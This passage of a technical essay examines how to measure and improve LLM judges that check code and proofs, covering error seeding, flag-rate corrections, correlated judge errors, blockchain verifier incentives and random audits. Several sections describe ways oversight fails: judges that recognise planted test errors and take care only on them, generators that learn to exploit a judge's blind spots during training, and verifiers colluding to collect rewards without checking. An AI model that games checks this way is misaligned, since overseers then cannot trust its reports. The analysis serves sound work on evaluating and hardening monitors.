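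The case therefore supports the threshold argument only in part. The bounty influenced the threshold, and the flood of false claims is what one would expect when J is large and F is close to zero. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no similar flood. The reports curl received improved later because AI tools became better at telling real problems from imaginary ones, which, in the terms used for judges, is an improvement in discrimination.

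AI tools without any bounty can still set the threshold too low. In November 2026, a scanner run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was good at finding bugs, with 41 of the 45 reports describing real problems, but it labeled far too many of them vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the confirmation rate.

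Accurate reports still take time to read, which is one reason OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision over recall. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings that would take about $128,000 of engineers' time to review. In October, the curl project began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the change as a way to survive the flood of reports.

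Even a very small reward can come with more true reports than anyone can read. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long credited $2.56 to the first person to report an error in certain books (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In November 2026, he stopped looking at new reports because readers using language models were sending them faster than one person could check them (Knuth, *Moratorium*, 2026). The vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that other readers had already found. Paying only the first finder removes the reward for a repeat, but readers usually can't know whether someone else has already reported an error, and Knuth still has to read the repeats.

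## What catching planted errors shows about real ones

Truebit uses forced errors to keep verifiers paid and working. The operator of an LLM judge can plant errors just to measure the judge's recall. This requires no reward or training, so it works on a finished model. But the measured recall applies to real errors only if the judge catches them at the same rate as planted ones.

### How many errors a measurement needs

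Suppose a judge's true recall is r and the operator tests it on n known errors. About 95% of the time, the measured recall will fall within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of r. To measure a recall of 80% to within five percentage points, the operator needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

A margin of ten points takes only 62 known errors.

Without planting, the operator has to find those 246 errors among ordinary outputs, and can't rely on the judge to find them. If 1% of outputs are wrong, someone must fully check about 24,600 of them, which would take about 12 years of full-time work at an hour each. People also miss errors. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two reviewers read the same 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. With planted errors, the operator only has to run the judge on 246 altered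 outputs, which would cost about $3,700 to $6,200 at Anthropic's prices for code review.

A verifier's false-alarm rate can't be measured with planted errors, because measuring it requires correct outputs, often many of them. In *FinVerBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors planted in a set of financial statements and raised no false alarms on 43 clean ones. With 95% confidence, its recall on such errors was at least 95%, but its false-alarm rate could have been as high as 7%. Seven other test runs also had perfect recall, because they flagged every statement.

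### Estimating how many real errors remain

Known errors can also help estimate the number of unknown ones, a method called error seeding. Suppose an operator plants 50 errors in a batch of outputs and the judge catches 40, a recall of 80%. The judge also flags 12 real errors in the same batch, which a person confirms. If the judge catches real errors at the same rate, those 12 are 80% of the total, so the batch contained 12 / 0.8 = 15 real errors and the judge missed 3.

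With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough. A judge that catches 40 out of 50 could have a true recall from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total number of real errors at 13 to 18. The range widens further because chance also affects which real errors the judge catches.

The estimate of missed errors can be much further off if planted and real errors are not equally hard to catch. If the judge catches real errors only half as often as planted ones, its recall on real errors is 40%. The batch then contained 30 real errors, and the judge missed 18 of them instead of 3. The operator would see the same counts in both cases: 50 errors planted, 40 of those caught, and 12 real errors confirmed.

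*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an LLM to check 60 published AI papers. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, it caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Error seeding would therefore put the total in the 60 papers at about 438, or seven mistakes per paper instead of the four that the checker found. If the checker caught natural mistakes half as often as planted ones, the total would be nearly 880. The paper concludes more cautiously that the checker's own count is probably too low.

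### Correcting the flag rate

Error seeding requires someone to confirm every real error the judge flags. An operator who wants only the error rate can try to calculate it from the share of outputs the judge flags:

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

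p = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the 10,000-output example, the judge flags 6.5% of outputs, and the formula gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%, the true error rate. The next table shows the estimate when the operator's figures for the judge are slightly wrong.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 2.3% |
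| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |

Misjudging the false-alarm rate by one percentage point can cut the estimate to a third, whereas even a ten-point mistake in recall has little effect. With 9,800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, one point of the false-alarm rate accounts for 98 flags, and ten points of recall account for only 20.

The catch rate, which planted errors measure, therefore matters less than the false-alarm rate. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, the operator needs about 7,300 outputs known to be correct. Even then, the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.6%.

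Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true share is 0.1% and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%. About half of the violations the LLM reports would then be false. The company therefore adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as recall stays high enough. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until people have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

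A false-alarm rate measured once may not stay accurate. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models tell real citations from false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real citations in May 2026 but 15.4% in September. They attribute the difference to changes in the hosted service. If an operator had still used the May figure in September, with a recall of about 90%, the correction would have given an estimated error rate of about 10% for a list with no false citations. The false-alarm rate also depends on the material being checked. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real citations to older papers but 76% of those to papers published after its training.

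The labels can also be wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used a numerical check on mathematical statements that people or models had translated into formal language. The check flagged 41 statements that a dataset had labelled correct, and experts found a real defect in every one. An operator who trusted the labels would have counted all 41 as false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its scoring, which treats every finding as false unless it matches one of 150 planted errors.

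The correction fails completely for a judge that approves everything, because the formula's denominator, Youden's J, is zero for such a judge. Zhang and colleagues found a case like this in the food-ordering agent, whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch although human review confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the formula can't give an error rate above zero.

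The problem was mostly how the company had connected the judge to the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use its notes or scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Planting errors of the same kinds would have exposed the problem quickly, because the gate would have missed them all. But it wouldn't have shown how many real defects there were, because with no planted or real errors caught, the error-seeding estimate would be zero divided by zero.

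### Planted and real errors in code

The closest comparison in code comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing circuits written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a bug from a model's failed attempt, and a version with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The models saw one version at a time.

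| Type of bug | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9 of 504 | 98.2% |
| Real | 28 of 504 | 94.4% |

The models missed real bugs three times as often as planted ones, and 10 of the 12 did worse on real bugs. They rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests, so a change in threshold doesn't explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

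A gap of four points can lead an operator to underestimate how many errors escape. Suppose these models reviewed designs with 1,000 real bugs and caught 944. An operator who relied on the catch rate for planted bugs would estimate a total of 961 and conclude that only 17 had escaped, when 56 had.

Mahmud also shows how mistakes in labelling and scoring can distort recall. Six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. They accounted for half of all apparent misses until Mahmud removed them. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%, so counting verdicts alone would overstate its recall.

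*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap for ordinary software. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models, had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 planted bugs but 0.066 on 50 real pull requests.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for those with real bugs, and the models did much worse on long changes. Kumar and colleagues also counted every section that developers removed or changed in a fix as a bug location. Some of those sections contained only formatting or unrelated tidying, so a model could lose marks for rightly ignoring them.

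The same model scored 0.364 on a different set of 50 real pull requests, where people had listed the problems a reviewer should find. This suggests that the automatic labels caused much of the drop, although the two sets differed in other ways. But 0.364 is still less than half of 0.847. An operator can at least remove the difference in length by planting errors in changes of ordinary size.

### Planted and real errors in mathematics

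There seems to be no direct comparison of recall on planted and natural errors for judges of written proofs. The nearest evidence concerns small models checking their own steps. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, 2025) trained three models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors. One gave 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, followed by a statement that this was a mistake and the right answer, 96,252.

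After training, the models continued solutions that stopped right after an error. The planting program made some of these errors, and models trained without planted errors made the others. The table shows how often each model detected the error.

| Model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

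Making the planted errors look realistic did not prevent this. In multiplication, the planting program could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors digit for digit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the context in which the errors appear. One plausible explanation is that natural errors occur where the model favors the wrong answer, while the program plants the same errors where the model would have favored the right one.

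These models had about a billion parameters and had trained on the planted errors, so the gap could be much smaller for a strong, separate judge. The result is more worrying when the judge and the generator use the same underlying model, as OpenAI's code reviewer and Codex do.

The mix of planted errors matters as well. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that two LLM judges accepted had errors of reasoning or structure, such as unjustified leaps, false claims and incomplete arguments. These errors may be the most common, so they aren't necessarily the hardest to find. But an operator who planted mainly misapplied theorems would learn little about how well a verifier catches errors of reasoning or structure.

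Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong calculations and 50% of unjustified leaps. If 80% of the planted errors are wrong calculations and the rest are leaps, its measured recall is 82%. If real errors have the reverse proportions, its recall on them is only 58%. The operator can avoid this mistake by measuring recall separately for each kind of error, but each kind then needs its own sample of about 246 errors, or fewer if a wider margin of error is acceptable.

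Planting errors lets the operator control the mix of errors, which is why Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors meant to lower a proof's grade by a particular number of points. But the severity of a planted error can be uncertain. When experts regraded 50 proofs in which a model had planted errors, they gave the intended grade 67% of the time and came within one point of it, on a seven-point scale, 83% of the time.

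Planted errors are often hardest to compare with natural ones where planting is most useful. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) planted errors in explanations of security holes because no labels existed for the real reasoning errors. Without those labels, nobody can measure a judge's recall on the real errors.

### Omissions and other evidence from outside code and mathematics

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of LLM judge on medical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. They measured how often a judge gave a flawed note a lower score than the same note without the flaw. Guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact.

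All of these errors were planted, so the difference comes from the kind of error rather than its source. But operators can easily plant errors that don't represent real ones. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. An operator who only altered facts would measure recall on the less common kind and overestimate how many real errors the verifier catches. The equivalent omission in code is a missing check on a user's input, and in mathematics it is a missing case in a proof.

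Omissions are also harder to plant. Notes often repeat important facts, so only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the group's checks. Judges found more omissions when they listed the facts from the conversation and looked for each one in the note. But thresholds chosen on the planted errors did not carry over to notes from commercial products.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes a case where planted errors pointed to a real weakness. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with patient data. Of these, 38 were skipped laboratory checks that the task required, and the benchmark's automatic grader accepted all 38. A stricter rule-based checker then flagged nine of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result it needed to justify its decision.

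The planted errors therefore exposed a blind spot that also affected real runs. But the comparison on unmodified runs included only the grader and the rule-based checker, so it doesn't show whether the LLM judges, which caught most of the planted errors, would do equally well on natural ones.

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. Kim and colleagues made most of their false citations by altering real citations, so each usually had only one wrong detail. False citations from published papers typically had several wrong details, which gave a judge more chances to notice one. Almost all the models had the most trouble with titles that differed from the real one by a word or two and with authors swapped in from another paper.

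These studies concern medicine and citations, so their exact rates don't apply to code or mathematics. An operator can test whether the judge catches real errors as often as planted ones by running it on errors found without its help, such as through bug reports. About 80 real errors and 80 planted ones would usually be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 80% recall. Even then, the real errors may be more obvious than those nobody has reported.

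### Judges that recognise planted errors

Companies that hire crowd workers often mix test questions with known answers into the work. Workers who see the same test questions repeatedly can learn to recognise them, and then take care only with those. An LLM judge can't learn this way once its training is over if it reviews each item in a fresh context. But it could learn what planted errors look like during training, if it was trained on them deliberately or if a published test set ended up in its training data.

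Suppose a judge recognises half of the planted errors by such marks and catches 60% of the others by checking. Its measured recall is 80%, but it catches only 60% of real errors.

Kim and colleagues took two precautions against this. They hid the web addresses in their citations so that a judge couldn't just test whether a link worked. They also added unique markers to the entries, so that if a model reproduced a marker, they would know it had memorised the entries.

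Operators can also make harmless alterations by the same process as the harmful ones. Ghafouri reordered fields or added a zero after a decimal in 60 records and found that this had little effect on the judges. An operator who plants errors in code can reuse the alterations discarded as harmless, such as replacing `>= 50` with `> 49` in the shipping function. If the judge flags these more often than untouched code, it is probably reacting to signs of tampering rather than to errors.

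A more capable judge can pass this check even if it gives ordinary code much less attention. If it recognises an altered function and examines it with extra care, it will correctly approve the harmless version and flag the harmful one, so the operator would see excellent results on both.

### Errors that shift during training

Planted errors can also become less like real ones over time. A generator trained with the judge's approval as its reward learns to avoid the errors that the judge catches, but it isn't rewarded for avoiding the ones that the judge misses.

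Suppose wrong calculations and unjustified leaps each appear in 1% of a generator's proofs, and no proof contains both. The judge catches 95% of the wrong calculations and 40% of the leaps. Training then removes 90% of the wrong calculations and leaves the leaps as common as before.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with wrong calculations | 1% | 0.1% |
| Proofs with unjustified leaps | 1% | 1% |
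| Recall on real errors | 67.5% | 45% |
| Recall on a fixed, evenly mixed set of planted errors | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Wrong proofs that the judge accepts | 0.65% | 0.61% |

The judge hasn't changed, so its recall on the planted errors is the same. The generator now makes 45% fewer errors, but the share of proofs with an undetected error has barely fallen. If the generator learned to make more unjustified leaps because the judge accepted them, that share would rise.

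In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier for mathematics answers whose results on a fixed test were misleading. Extra training improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. But when they used it to train a generator, the generator's reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps while its true score, which GPT-4o estimated by comparing answers with known ones, fell. This did not happen when they trained a generator with the original verifier.

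An operator can reduce this problem by regularly replacing the planted errors with new ones modelled on the generator's recent mistakes. The new set will still lag behind the generator's mistakes, because the operator can copy only those that someone has already noticed.

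## Ways to test a verifier's effort without planting errors

Blockchain researchers have also designed tests of effort that work on correct outputs. The theorem in *It Takes Two* doesn't apply to these tests because the verifier must report something it could know only by redoing the computation, not just "success" or "fail".

### Evidence of work on correct outputs

In the second half of their paper, Mamageishvili and Felten make verifiers post a short message about a small, random share of claims. A verifier has to compute the result to find out whether it must post. It hashes the result together with its secret key and a number from the generator, and it must post if the hash falls below a set value. Only the generator and that verifier can work out the hash, so other verifiers can't copy the response. A verifier that responds wrongly loses its stake.

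Let P be the chance that a claim requires a post, C the cost of a check, c the cost of posting, m the payment for a correct post and L the stake. Checking earns P(m − c) − C on average, and skipping in silence earns −PL. Checking is therefore better when

P > C / (m − c + L)

If a check and a post each cost $1, the payment is $101 and the stake is $900, P has to be above 0.1%. But at 0.1%, verifiers would earn only 10 cents per claim for a $1 check and wouldn't want to take part. P has to be above 1% to cover their costs, even ignoring what they could earn by investing the stake elsewhere. The operator then pays each verifier about the cost of a check, as with a jackpot, but every verifier checks every claim and nobody has to plant an error.

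*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a simpler version, the Randomized Attention Test. A rollup's claim is a single hash at the top of a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. Occasionally, a program on Ethereum picks a random verifier, which must submit the two hashes just below the top one before a deadline. A verifier that has kept up with the rollup already has them.

A verifier that doesn't answer pays a penalty. With N verifiers, keeping up is worthwhile when its cost per claim is no more than the chance of a test, divided by N, times the penalty. Lee assumes that a verifier's computer costs $600 a month and that a new claim appears every ten minutes, which comes to about 14 cents per claim. With ten verifiers and a penalty of $498, testing 0.28% of claims is enough. Each verifier would face a test about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, but that figure fits a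 monthly cost of $200.)

A dishonest generator might manipulate the random draw so that no test falls on a false claim. According to Lee, this wouldn't help the generator, because verifiers would still check every claim to be ready for tests on honest claims. A bigger weakness is that the answer to a test is the same for every verifier, so a lazy verifier could copy it from a diligent one.

Koch and Reitwießner proposed replacing Truebit's jackpots with a "proof of independent execution", which makes such copying risky. Each party hired for a task records the computer's state at every step, mixes a secret into each record and builds a tree of hashes from the records. It then publishes the top hash and one record, which the top hash determines. To copy the work, another party would need either all the records, which Koch and Reitwießner assume are harder to send than to recompute, or a shared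 secret. Anyone who learns a party's secret can claim half its deposit.

Koch and Reitwießner say that proving you have checked a computation, especially a correct one, is an open problem. Their scheme avoids the problem by having every party compute the answer from scratch.

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar record to run a lottery. Each verifier combines the record of its computation with its own key and wins a bounty if the resulting number is low enough. Other verifiers can check a winning claim because they have done the same computation, and a verifier that makes a false claim loses its whole stake. If one check in a hundred wins and each check costs $1, the bounty has to be above $100 for checking to be profitable. Sheng and colleagues ran the system on an Ethereum test network, with ten operators watching two rollups.

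If all the verifiers agreed on the same invented record, their tickets would match and they would collect bounties without doing any work. Sheng and colleagues show that a contract with deposits could hold such a cartel together and that its members would earn more than honest verifiers do. They propose paying members who secretly report the cartel.

Landis suggests hidden rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a verifier would find by searching properly but not by challenging at random. The rewards would compensate the verifier for checking honest claims if they were worth, on average, at least as much as a search costs. Landis doesn't explain how to hide them.

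### What an LLM judge could show instead

An operator could ask an LLM judge for similar evidence along with its verdict. The examples below use the shipping function and the equation x² = xy from earlier.

| Evidence | Example | How the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted test output | What `shipping(50)` returns | Run the function |
| Recomputed intermediate value | Every x that satisfies x² = xy when y = 5 | Solve it separately (0 and 5) |
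| Executed test | A new test and a log of its run | Run the test again |
| Located step | The line of the proof that needs x > 0 | Compare with an annotated proof |

In training, questions like these could make checking more rewarding than blind approval, even when the outputs are correct. In the earlier example with 2% errors and a length penalty of 0.03, a perfect check received an average reward of 0.97 and blind approval received 0.98. Suppose the judge also received 0.05 for correctly predicting a test output, which it could do only after a full check. Checking would then average 1.02, which is more than blind approval would receive even if no outputs were wrong.

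By the same calculation, the bonus should work under standard GRPO, where a jackpot has little effect. On a correct output, a full check would receive a higher reward than a quick approval, so training would reinforce it. But the judge would learn to do only as much work as the question required. If it could predict the output by reading three lines, the bonus would not reward it for reading the rest.

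Even honest evidence of this kind shows only that the judge did some work. Suppose the shipping function contains the planted error, `> 50` instead of `>= 50`. A judge that traces the code will correctly predict that `shipping(50)` returns 5, but it may still approve the function if it has overlooked the rule that orders of $50 ship free. A judge can also point to the line that divides by x and wrongly accept the division as valid.

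This gap is small for a rollup, where checking means redoing a fixed computation. Even then, Lee warns that passing the test doesn't show that a verifier could win a dispute, and cites a 2024 incident in which the rollup Kroma had a misconfigured virtual machine.

In code review and proof reading, careful verifiers also won't all produce the same record. One reviewer may trace the boundary cases, while another runs the program or looks up how the rest of the project uses it, so hashes of their notes wouldn't match. A model may not even reproduce its own notes. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, points out that commercial models can give different outputs on identical inputs, even at the settings meant to remove randomness. An auditor who repeats a check and gets a different verdict therefore can't conclude that the original judge cheated.

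Kadaboina separates the record of a decision from the judgement behind it. An auditor can confirm that a medical guideline contains the passage an AI system quoted, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

Proof that a particular model ran is still useful when a customer pays another company to check outputs. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* describes a test that spot-checks values along one path through a model's internal computation, which takes far less work than proving every step. Researchers tried several ways of forging these values, and none passed. But a model that approves everything would pass this test as easily as a good judge would.

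### Paying verifiers for matching reports

Peer prediction pays each verifier according to how its report compares with another verifier's, so nobody has to know which outputs are wrong. Paying for agreement alone would fail, because two verifiers could both always report "success" without checking. More sophisticated schemes base payments on how likely each report is. Zhao and colleagues explain in *It Takes Two* that a widely used family of these schemes fails when cheating is very rare, because nobody can estimate its frequency well and payments can grow without limit.

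Zhao and colleagues' mechanism, capture-the-flag peer prediction, adds "flags" at a known rate. A flag is a deliberate error or a harmless mark that a verifier can find only by checking. Each verifier reports what it found without seeing the others' reports, and a table sets the payment for each pair of reports. They choose the payments so that honest checking makes a profit and every other fixed strategy loses money, as long as the other verifiers are honest. With more than two verifiers, each receives its average score against the others.

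Suppose a check costs $1 and always finds a flag if there is one. Two verifiers each get $10 if both report a flag and $2 if neither does, and each loses $20 if their reports differ. The table shows what one verifier earns per output, after the cost of checking, when the other is honest.

| Strategy | Flags in 10% of outputs | No flags |
|---|---|---|
| Check and report truthfully | $1.80 | $1.00 |
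| Always report "no flag" | −$0.20 | $2.00 |
| Always report "flag" | −$17.00 | −$20.00 |

Without flags, a verifier earns twice as much by skipping the check as by doing it. The mechanism therefore still depends on planting something, though not necessarily an error.

If both verifiers always report "no flag", each earns $2, which is more than honest checking pays. Zhao and colleagues make their payments robust against collusion by a small group of verifiers, but not by all of them. An operator who knows where the flags are can avoid this by scoring verifiers on them directly. Comparing reports is then useful only for outputs where nobody knows the truth.

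On those outputs, the mechanism relies on the assumption that verifiers err independently, meaning that once the truth about an output is fixed, one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of detecting a real error are known. The payments can discourage a judge from reporting an error that another judge is likely to miss. If two matching reports of a real error also pay $10 each, a judge that has found an error does better by reporting it only if the other judge has more than a 42% chance of reporting it too. Training judges with such payments could teach them not to report subtle errors.

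### Judges that make the same mistakes

In the 10,000-output example, the careful judge misses 40 of the 200 errors. If a second judge had the same recall and its misses were independent, both would miss only 8. In general, if each judge misses a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss 26 errors instead of 8.

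The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation covers all their mistakes in choosing between responses, so it may differ from the correlation between missed errors in code or proofs.

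Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number for these three judges is 1.4. Ten judges built from five small open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, had an effective number of about 3.5. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence but did not always improve the verdicts. A mixed group of 11 had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

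In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

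Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one provider (0.40) as across several (0.42). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used classifiers to extract verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but did not remove their shared blind spot.

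The evidence from coding is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had language models judge whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On coding tasks, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on average. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions as requirements.

However, a low overlap doesn't establish independence. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each were wrong on 30%. An overlap of 20.6% could therefore be close to the level expected by chance or several times that level.

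Asking the same judge again is less promising. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 checked 48 olympiad proofs with critical errors and accepted 7 of them. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor showing the model a correct solution fixed this. Current models may do better, but repeated votes can remove only the mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

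*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. The paper also shows that shared blind spots limit the benefit of adding verifiers. If every verifier always misses the same 5% of errors, recall cannot exceed 95%, however many verifiers are used.

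### Spending strong checks selectively

An operator can also use a cheap judge on every output and save a stronger check, such as careful human review, for the doubtful ones. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a policy that accepts an output if the judge's score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and sends it to the stronger check if the score falls between two thresholds. They prove that a policy of this form is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.9, for example, are correct 90% of the time.

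Suppose a strong check costs $10, accepting a wrong output costs $200 and rejecting a correct one costs $20. Accepting an output with score w then costs 200(1 − w) dollars on average, and rejecting it costs 20w. The operator should accept outputs that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.5 and send the rest to the strong check.

The scores must also differ between outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a judge that gives every output a score of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated. Accepting an output then costs $4 on average, which is less than a strong check costs, so the policy accepts every output.

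#### Random audits

Calibrated scores are hard to guarantee, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. When a strong check finds an output wrong, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the output had scored above it, and lowers the threshold slightly otherwise. The algorithm also sends a small random share of confidently accepted and rejected outputs to the strong check. Without these audits, it could accept almost everything and never detect its mistakes.

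Audits can measure a judge's misses without planted errors. In the 10,000-output example, auditing a tenth of the 9,350 accepted outputs would take 935 strong checks and find about 4 of the 40 missed errors. These errors occurred naturally, so the operator doesn't have to wonder whether they are realistic, as with planted ones. But with only four errors found, the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 102.

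In a rollup, random checks also have to deter cheating. A generator that could steal $1 billion and would lose a $1 million stake if caught stays honest, by Landis's formula, only if the chance of a check is above 99.9%. An operator whose generator makes accidental mistakes can audit much less often, because the audits only have to measure the errors.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of wrong outputs that are accepted without a strong check will probably stay below a chosen target plus a margin. The margin shrinks as the number of wrong outputs grows, regardless of the total number of outputs. Suppose the target is 5%, the algorithm audits 10% of confident decisions and its step size is 0.1. After 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, the margin at 95% confidence is about 88 percentage points. This puts the guaranteed limit at about 93%, which is nearly useless. Reducing the margin to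 five points would take about 37,000 errors, or 1.85 million outputs at an error rate of 2%.

This is a worst-case bound, and in the group's experiments the error rates settled near their targets. In one experiment, the policy judged each digit a model proposed for small Sudoku puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
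| Two thresholds, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

With the 1% target, the policy used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores from the weaker checks were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems using 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8. Errors were common in these tasks, so the results don't show how well the thresholds adapt when errors are rare.

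#### Choosing the strong check

Escalating from a cheap check to a stronger one improves accuracy only if the stronger one is right where the cheap one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap classifier called Jev with three LLM judges that cost 16 to 325 times as much, using essays, conversations and other texts that people had graded. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have.

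Escalating Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that such a system mainly saves money. For code and mathematics, a better strong check would be one less likely to share the judge's mistakes, such as running a test, checking a formal proof or asking an expert.
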